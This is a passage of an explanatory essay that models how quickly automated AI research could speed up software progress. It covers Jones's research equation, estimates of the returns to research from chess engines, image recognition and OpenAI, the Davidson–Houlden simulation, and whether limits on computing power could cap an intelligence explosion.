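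Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of the research effort needed to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. When λ is 1, the level of technology depends only on the total amount of research done, whatever β is. A century of research that grows by 4.3% a year, the American average since the 1930s, adds up to about 1,700 years of work by the starting staff. To fit that into ten years, research effort would have to double about once a year. That is far below the growth in AI work that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, though duplication or weak links would raise the requirement. Progress on that scale doesn't need r to be above 1, but if r is below 1, it lasts only as long as someone keeps adding computers.

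## Putting AI researchers into the model, 2021 to 2025

When AI systems replace the human staff in Jones's equation, L becomes cA, computing power times efficiency, and the growth exponent p becomes 1 + λ − β. If nobody adds computers, research can speed up only if A rises. Epoch AI suggests measuring A here as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields, so when A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers.

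With c constant, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. The length of each doubling, as a multiple of the one before, is therefore

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

Doublings get shorter only if r is above 1, and for a given r, λ determines how quickly their length changes.

### Ten doublings

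Suppose λ is 0.6, so that twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The last three columns show time in multiples of how long the first doubling takes.

| r | β | p | Each doubling, relative to the last | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 575 |

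In the long run, the outcome depends heavily on r. With r at 1.2, A becomes infinite after 15 times as long as the first doubling takes. By then, the system with r at 0.8 has improved only about 640-fold.

Over ten doublings, roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, r matters much less. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take seven and a half months with r at 1.2 and under a year and a half with r at 0.8. The starting speed matters about as much. If the first doubling takes two months instead of one, the system with r at 1.2 needs 15 months. Whether r is just above or just below 1 therefore matters mostly after the first thousandfold improvement.

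The threshold also depends on c staying constant, which Epoch AI calls a conservative assumption. If computing power grows at a rate n and r is below 1, software settles into steady exponential growth at the rate

g = n·r/(1−r)

When r is 0.8, software doubles four times for each doubling of computing power, whereas doubling a human staff would produce only 0.8 software doublings. So even a feedback loop that would die out on its own can greatly amplify outside growth in computing power.

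### From the world economy to software alone

Tom Davidson did much of the work applying this model to AI, beginning with the whole economy. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, about ten times the current pace. He argued that AI could restore the loop in which output pays for workers who find ideas. He also found that economists' models typically produce steady exponential growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, a narrow condition like Yudkowsky's keyhole. If the value is slightly off, growth heads towards infinity or fades to zero. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible.

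Two years later, Davidson (2023) simulated the approach to full automation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, where effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the model, companies spend more, chips and software improve, and AI does a growing share of the research behind both. The median takeoff lasted about three years, and 80% of the simulated takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

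For software, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of quality, which would be just enough for a software loop to accelerate. He based this on a "shaky" estimate of spending growth and an assumption that software for training advanced AI doubles in quality every two and a half years. Most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years, which would have raised r to between about 1.6 and 3.1. He thought it more likely than not that software would accelerate by itself once AI matched human professionals. But the returns to software research ranked fourth among his inputs in their effect on the length of takeoff, behind the computing power needed to train human-level AI, the gap between partial and full automation, and the penalty for working in parallel.

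Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Eth, covers only software, leaving out chips and spending. A software intelligence explosion here means self-sustaining acceleration while the hardware stays the same and humans no longer do the research. The paper's toy model is the 1996 halving series with rising difficulty, in months instead of years. AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one example and 1.5 times as many in the other. With λ at 1, these correspond to an r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

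Eth and Davidson's most useful example is a fizzle, in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from hardware, spending and software together. A year of fizzling could therefore feel much like recent years, except that it would start from AI that can already do all of its own research. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

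They also suggest that growth might stay close to exponential even though nothing in the technology keeps r at exactly 1. People might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. If so, the effective value of r would depend partly on politics, and no one could infer it from records of past research.

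Forethought lowered its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for constant hardware, and called an explosion at least "decently likely". In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) gave the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, about 75% if AI also designs the chips, and about 90% if it also builds them.

### Simulating an explosion

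In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how fast an explosion would be and how far it would go, which the threshold doesn't determine. Their simulation begins on the day an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more computing power, and nobody pauses to check the results.

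Their equation is Jones's, with the addition that research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. They assume that each supplies half of the input. Since the computing power for experiments doesn't grow in the simulation, only half of λ contributes to the feedback loop, so a λ of 0.6 has an effective value of 0.3. They call this product p, which is unrelated to the growth exponent. Their central value of r is 1.2, which makes β 0.25 and the growth exponent 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05.

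That is very close to an exponential. If we use 0.3 instead of 0.6 in the ten-doublings example, ten doublings take 8.6 times as long as the first doubling when r is 1.2, and 12.8 times as long when r is 0.8.

The simulation goes from one doubling of software to the next.

1. It sets the length of the first doubling by dividing three months, the authors' estimate for recent years, by the initial speed-up from automation.
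2. It multiplies this by 2^(0.3(1/r − 1)), or the same formula with another value in place of 0.3, to get the length of the next doubling.
3. It lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software hits a ceiling beyond which it can't improve.
4. It repeats the last two steps until progress stops.

The authors ran this many times, drawing four inputs at random from the ranges in this table.

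| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' guesses and an economic formula, mostly 10 to 28, which the authors lowered |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | A measured 1.4 for image recognition, then five adjustments |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | A list of possible gains over human learning |
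| Effect of more AI researchers (λ, halved) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values for λ and for the share of thinking in research |

Only r starts from a measurement of research and its results, and the adjustments raise that figure to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. The estimate of the speed-up comes mostly from asking AI researchers how much faster they would work with abundant help. Their answers are informed opinions, since none of them has had 900 times as much thinking available.

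The ceiling is the most speculative input. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, so AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before matching human learning. They then list reasons AI could do better than people: a brain sees very little data for its size, much of that data is irrelevant to the job, and evolution had to work with slow, local connections. Their guesses for these gains added up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they cut the upper figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

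The results are in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. The paper attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. For comparison, the advance from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took three years.

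The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and says readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. It expresses more confidence in the broad conclusion that, averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times faster and might be more than ten times faster, but won't be thirty times faster without a major change in how AI works.

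### What drives the results

To test how much of this comes from the feedback loop, one can remove it and assume that software progress stays at its initial speed for a year. Fitting three years of AI progress into that year then requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years requires at least 20. The paper spreads its probability evenly over each doubling of the speed-up between 2 and 32, so the chances are about 60% and 17%.

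| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant initial speed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year figures are almost the same with and without feedback, partly by coincidence, because runs that accelerate roughly cancel out runs that slow down or hit the ceiling. The paper's headline numbers could therefore be derived from the guessed range of initial speed-ups alone, with no growth equation. Feedback matters for the four-month figures, since no run could fit ten years of progress into four months without accelerating.

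In the central case, almost all of the speed comes from the eightfold jump on the first day, and the loop adds very little, even though the central estimate of r is above 1. As r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it drops below 1 after one sixth of the distance to the ceiling, when efficiency has improved about 70-fold. After that, progress slows. At its fastest, software improves only about 10 to 30% faster than at the start, depending on how one converts the distance to the ceiling into doublings.

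The ceiling therefore limits total progress and determines how quickly r falls. While Eth and Davidson's example keeps r constant, this simulation lowers it in a straight line, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might get much worse long before the ceiling, or stay high until just below it. Their claim that progress won't be thirty times faster also follows directly from the choice of ceiling, because no run allows more than 16 years of progress.

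The paper's estimate of about 60% for the probability that software progress accelerates at all comes from its range for r. If r is spread evenly on a log scale from 0.4 to 3.6, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cited the same range but put the probability at about 50%. The range comes from multiplying and dividing the paper's best guess by three, so it can't show which estimate is right.

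Full automation on the first day is another strong assumption. Weaker systems speed up research beforehand and make some of the easier improvements. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this has already begun. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which the speed-up builds over five years, starting with higher returns and a more distant ceiling because software is less advanced then. They say their main conclusion holds, and the chance of three years of progress in one year is about the same, at 59%. But the chance of ten years in one year rises from 17% to 32%, which they attribute to the more aggressive inputs.

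The equation also has only one measure of AI ability, so the authors have to express better researchers as an equivalent number of extra researchers. They say that software has "doubled" if an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. By their formula, thinking 30 times as fast helps about as much as having 290 times as many copies. The conversion for general ability is much less certain. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a better model, is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and the authors chose 2. With the same adjustments, choosing 1.7 would have made the central r about 1.0 instead of 1.2, and choosing 2.5 would have made it 1.5.

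This conversion could overstate or understate progress. If a research problem needs an insight that no current system can reach, a million more copies may not solve it. But a slightly better system might solve it at once, and then the number of copies would understate the progress.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that Jones's equation is probably misleading when applied so far outside the conditions in which it has been observed. Real research has limited room for parallel work and needs computing power, so scaling up only the number of researchers can overstate progress. In Bloom and colleagues' data, chip research grew 18-fold over 43 years, whereas the simulation begins with a 900-fold increase in thinking on a single day. Estimates of r from historical data describe how software responded to a research staff that grew gradually and had more computers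 every year. They are the best evidence available, but how much of that response would hold after such a sudden increase is still a matter of judgment.

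## Measuring the returns to AI research

Most estimates of r for AI assume a balanced growth path and divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. People disagree about both growth rates, and small disagreements are enough to move the estimate across the threshold of 1.

### A worked case

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, November 2025) gives growth figures for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT three years earlier. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill estimate that training efficiency for language models improved about threefold a year.

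r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. These figures imply that efficiency doubled 1.59 times a year and staff doubled 1.23 times. If staff is the only research input, r is 1.59/1.23, or 1.29.

But AI research also uses a lot of computing power for experiments, and OpenAI's computing doubled 1.88 times a year. To combine researchers and computing, economists weight each by its share of spending. A company that spends its budget well moves money between the two until the last dollar brings the same progress from either. An input that takes two-thirds of the budget then has an elasticity of two-thirds. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, so computing's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, included stock pay and used a broader definition of research, and they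 settled on 67%. With that weight, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year, and r is 0.96.

So r for the same company over the same three years is above 1 if one counts only people and below 1 if one also counts computers. With these growth rates, any computing share above 56% puts r below 1.

Counting people much more broadly moves r further in the other direction. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. Dividing the same threefold gain by that figure gives an r of 5.3.

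Neither count of people is clearly right, and counts of chip researchers had the same problem. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique called residual connections that builds heavily on research in computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the people who did that work, while a count of the whole sector includes many people who had nothing to do with training efficiency. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the narrow count makes the estimate of r too low, though they mention that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the leading models.

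### The chess engine

Systematic work on r for software began with the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues. They compared four methods.

- Dividing the growth rates needs only two averages and is good enough for a rough estimate.
- Linear regression uses the logarithms of Jones's equation, which turn it into a straight-line relationship. It fails if efficiency ever stands still or falls, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.
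- Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the equation and looks for the λ and β that make the observed history most probable. It needs a lot of data.
- Bayesian estimation starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it with whatever data exist, even a single growth rate.

The best data Erdil's team found were for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers publish how many rating points each new version gains and how many points a given amount of extra computing time adds. The team used the second figure to convert the first into efficiency, counting about 100 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, with a daily record of effort.

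Maximum likelihood estimation gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). This r is below the threshold of 1 by only a little more than one standard error, so the data don't rule out an r above 1.

Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. Division works only if growth is steady, and here it probably wasn't. With the fitted values, 23% more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish's 55% growth rate should have been falling by about a sixth every year. Efficiency also made a large jump in 2020, when the program started to judge positions with a small neural network. The fitted model allows for jumps, but its simulations rarely produce one as large.

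Chess is also a rare case in which the data show that research effort mattered. The model fits significantly better than one in which effort has no effect (p = 0.004), whereas the same test on US economic data gives p = 0.13. However, developers may run more tests when the project looks promising, which could bias the result in either direction.

For AI takeoff, the choice to measure effort by the number of tests matters more. In a test, computers play games to find out whether a change helps, so the number of tests is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers. It is little help in estimating how much faster Stockfish would have improved if its developers had had more ideas but the same number of computers. Epoch AI still gives the chess estimate more weight than those for other kinds of software, because the chess data are the best, and calls it weak evidence against an explosion.

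### Why smooth records hide λ and β

Suppose efficiency and research effort both double every year for ten years. Then r is 1, but the record would look the same whether λ and β were both 0.3 or both 1. As long as both curves are smooth, the boost from a higher λ cancels the drag from a higher β.

The difference appears only when effort changes abruptly. If the staff suddenly grew tenfold, progress would be twice as fast with λ at 0.3 and ten times as fast with λ at 1. Automating research could cause such a jump, so λ would then matter a great deal, but we can't estimate it from a history of smooth growth.

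Collecting more years of data barely helps to separate λ from β if the curves stay smooth. In data for the US economy, the logarithms of technology and of the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are about as informative for this purpose as three independent observations.

Most kinds of AI software lack even a yearly series and have only an average growth rate over several years. The Bayesian method can use this average, but its estimates are imprecise. For image recognition, it gives a λ from 0.3 to 6 and a β from 0.2 to 4. The median λ is 1.4, which would mean that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Ho and Whitfill find such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β separately.

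The ratio has a much narrower range, 0.8 to 2.4, with a median of 1.44. But Erdil's team chose starting assumptions that make steady exponential growth the typical outcome, which pulls the result towards the 1.45 given by simple division. Only the chess software record is detailed enough to check simple division, which gave an estimate nearly three times too high. If the error were as large for image recognition, its r would be about 0.5.

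### The estimates side by side

The table also includes a rough figure from Cunningham and colleagues. They assume that efficiency, staff and computing for experiments all triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. Tadepalli's figure is part of a larger calibration and relies mainly on how fast AI is getting cheaper to run.

| Source | Software | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
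| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
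| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, adjusted from image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from their inputs | Language models, OpenAI since late 2022 | Staff and computing | 0.96 | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and computing | 1 | – |
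| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals, except for Davidson and Houlden's rougher one.

Ten of the eleven central values lie between 0.8 and 2, but this fairly good agreement is less impressive than it looks because several of the estimates share data. Davidson and Houlden started from the image recognition result of Erdil's team, and Tadepalli gives some weight to the same image recognition data. All but two of the ranges also include 1. The exceptions are language models measured by papers, whose range only just stays above 1, and SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

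The figure for SAT solvers also has the weakest basis, because nobody measured the two-year doubling time behind it. Erdil's team inferred it from a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The r for SAT solvers is so high mostly because the number of authors in the field grew by only about 8% a year, compared with almost 90% in image recognition.

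Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how people measure research effort. For language models, the estimate of r is 1.89 if effort is measured by the number of papers and 0.96 if it is measured by OpenAI's staff and computing, because the number of papers grew more slowly than OpenAI's budget. Estimates differ even for image recognition, where Erdil's team got 1.44 by counting authors and Ho and Whitfill got 1.26 by counting papers.

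The estimates also define efficiency differently. Those for systems that learn by trial and error measure how much practice a system needs, while those for image recognition and most of those for language models measure the computation needed for training. The condition r > 1 holds exactly only when efficiency means the computation needed to run a system, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the same computers. Better training efficiency counts equally only if doubling the effective computation used for training makes each AI researcher as useful as two.

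More data of the same kind wouldn't settle these disagreements, because staff, computing and efficiency have all risen together and the data can't be used to isolate the effect of any one of them. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Randomizing the budgets would separate the effect of computing from the effects of everything else that grew with it. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much of past progress came from better training data. But testing an idea at the scale of a leading model takes as much computing as training one, which few organizations can afford.

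### How fast is efficiency improving?

Researchers don't observe efficiency directly, so they estimate it. Some pick a score on a test and track how much computation a model needs to reach it. Others fit an equation that predicts performance from computing power, and attribute any improvement that computing power doesn't explain to algorithms. As with total factor productivity, any error in the input figures becomes an error in A. This is a growing problem for AI, because the computing figures for models since 2024 are uncertain.

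The threefold gain in the worked case is close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in a 2024 paper. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (a yearly gain of 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold). The estimate covers only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

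Estimates that include later training are higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. For the cost of running models, Tadepalli uses an estimate based on the prices of models that anyone can download. Algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). Raw prices for a fixed level of ability fell much faster, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but hardware, pricing decisions and heavier spending on training also contributed.

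With OpenAI's growth rates, increasing the gain from threefold to 3.5-fold raises r from 1.29 to 1.47 if staff is the only input counted. If computing is counted too, r rises from 0.96 to 1.09, crossing the threshold of 1. A tenfold gain would make r 2.7 with staff alone, or 2.0 with both inputs.

The tenfold figure needs particular care because AI systems now do some of the research themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on its own coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This is also research effort, but a staff count leaves it out. Dividing a recent efficiency gain by staff growth alone therefore credits human researchers with the AI's work and gives an r that is too high. Cunningham and colleagues left AI effort out of their estimate, reasoning that its share of spending was probably still small and that their efficiency figure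 dated from 2024.

A single yearly rate may also hide changes in the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill assume in their calculation that software has improved at a constant rate, but they think the evidence for this is quite weak. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that an improvement saves the same fraction of computation in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the amount of computation that leading models use.

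They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli attributes 2,700-fold of this to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining changes, which would have helped equally at any scale, gave only a 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years, or about 9% a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the same work as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Both summaries can be right, because a change that helps most at large scale may still help somewhat at small scale. Combined with OpenAI's staff growth, 1.5-fold a year gives an r of 0.48 and 2.5-fold gives 1.08.

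So some of the apparent progress in algorithms may be due to growth in computing. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles every time training runs become ten times larger. Training computation for leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so this design would raise measured efficiency about 1.6-fold a year without any new ideas. If the total measured gain is 2.5-fold a year, research accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.6, and the staff-based estimate of r falls from 1.08 to 0.55.

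Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let C be an index of AI capabilities and T the computation used for training. The usual assumption is

C = A·T

so people calculate A by dividing C by T. The alternative is

C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough computation to make use of them.

Suppose A and T both start at 1 and double every year for ten years. Then T stops growing, while AI researchers keep doubling A.

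| Year | A | T | C if C = A·T | C if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 1.05 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 34 million | 1.05 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 1.05 million |

The two columns are identical for the first ten years, so nobody could use data from those years to tell which equation is right. If research effort also doubled every year, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 1 under either equation. But once computing stops growing, capabilities keep doubling under one equation and never improve again under the other.

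The stop is immediate only because A and T were equal in year ten. If T had been 100 times as large as A, better algorithms could have raised capabilities 100-fold, or just under seven doublings, before running out of computation to use. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit. But past growth in A happened while computing power was rising fast, and computing power wouldn't rise fast in a software intelligence explosion. To the extent that past gains depended on scale, an r estimated from them is too high for such an explosion.

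The same evidence could also mean that companies found algorithms suited to large scale because they were looking for them. While computing power was growing several-fold a year, they had little reason to improve small training runs. They also couldn't test algorithms that work well only on computers they didn't have, which may be why the known algorithms seem to keep pace with the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computing power stopped growing, researchers or AI systems would try to make better use of the computers they had, as university groups already do to some extent. On this reading, slow progress at small scale reflects a lack of interest, and fast progress with fixed computing power might still be possible.

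This is plausible, but the university groups also give reason to doubt it. They had small computers all along and a strong incentive to find methods that work well on them, yet small training runs improved much more slowly than large ones. One could answer that there are few academics compared with the AI workforce of an automated company, or that a study of known innovations misses those that nobody looked for. Ho and Whitfill's experiment with fixed computing budgets would be a more direct test than the historical record.

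## When research also needs computing power

A software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Those chips must run both the AI researchers and their experiments, since AI companies mostly test ideas by training models with and without them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies.

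Probably the best objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. A million artificial researchers can propose ideas far faster than the available chips can test them. They can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, progress slows because later improvements take more experiments to find.

### How far thinking can replace computing

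How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between thinking and computing. Let E be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Economists often combine two inputs with a production function in which σ is the same for every mix of them, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights it is

F = [½·E^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

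F is the total research effort. The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but F approaches √(E·L) as σ approaches 1. The table shows how F changes as the number of researchers grows from 1, with E held at 1.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

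With σ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers only about double the research effort, and adding more can't raise it beyond double. With σ at 2, the same increase in researchers raises research effort thirtyfold. At 0.83, research effort still has a ceiling, but that ceiling is as high as the largest initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

The top row shows why σ is hard to measure. Doubling the number of researchers raises the effort by 33% to 46% across this whole range of σ, so we can't learn much about the effect of a hundredfold change from data in which the mix of inputs changes only a little.

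### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

Jones's equation can take F as its research input, which gives dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1−β). Suppose that L grows in proportion to A, as before, while E stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when growth is then explosive. In the notation used here, with s for computing's share of research spending, their conditions are:

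| σ | Growth exponent p in the long run | Explosive if |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 − β | β is below 0 |
| Exactly 1 | 1 + (1 − s)λ − β | r is above 1/(1 − s) |
| Above 1 | 1 + λ − β | r is above 1 |

When σ is below 1, F eventually levels off just below its ceiling. From then on, the equation is the same as for a research staff of constant size, and p is above 1 only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. But then a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and β was positive for both computer chips and the chess engine Stockfish.

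Even a very high r speeds up growth only for a while. If r is 5 (the value for chips), λ is 1, σ is 0.5 and the inputs start out equal, the growth rate peaks at only 21% above its starting value, when software has become four times as efficient. After a 27-fold improvement, growth is back to its starting rate, and it keeps slowing. If σ is 0.83 instead, growth accelerates until software has improved about 1,000-fold, peaking at 2.6 times its starting rate. So a σ just below 1 rules out the singularity but allows a great deal of fast progress first.

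When σ = 1, there is no ceiling, but r has to exceed a higher threshold. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share at two-thirds, so r has to be above 3, and all of their estimates for AI software are lower than that. If the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final training runs all counts as research computing, and salaries are $700 million, computing's share is 87% and r has to be above 7. Davidson and Houlden also assume that σ is 1, with a share of one half, but their central r of 1.2 already adjusts for computing's share, so their threshold remains 1.

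### What AI companies did as computing got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their money between people and computing. A company that spends its research budget well responds to prices, and how strongly it responds depends on σ:

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant

Suppose the price of computing halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the company buys 1.4 times as much computing per researcher, so computing's share of its spending falls. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much, and the share rises.

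The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu measured the price of computing by the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using. Computing got much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that thinking is a good substitute for computing.

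The second version of the analysis assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, so experiments get bigger as those models grow. The input is the number of these near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. If people could easily replace experiments, the companies would have shifted towards people, but they didn't. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

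The same 27 observations suggest that an explosion is possible if each experiment uses a fixed amount of computation, but not if experiments have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change σ, and it changes σ completely.

A more basic problem with the second estimate is that its figures for research computing are assumed. No company publishes a yearly record, so Whitfill and Wu set research computing at one third of training computing throughout, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also means that once the regression holds training computing fixed, research computing can't vary either.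 The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies had fewer employees when staff were expensive relative to computing, and they didn't. But every company in this young industry was hiring as fast as it could, so their staffing is weak evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments.

The standard error of the first estimate understates its uncertainty. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of computing differently gives 0.89, which is below the threshold, although the paper describes all its checks as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They add that it is unclear whether the need for experimental computing rises with the size of training runs, which is the point on which the two versions differ.

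### Cheaper and better experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects the replies to the objection. The most important is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. E then grows along with A, as L does, and when both inputs double, research effort doubles at any value of σ. The exponent p returns to 1 + λ − β, and the threshold returns to r = 1.

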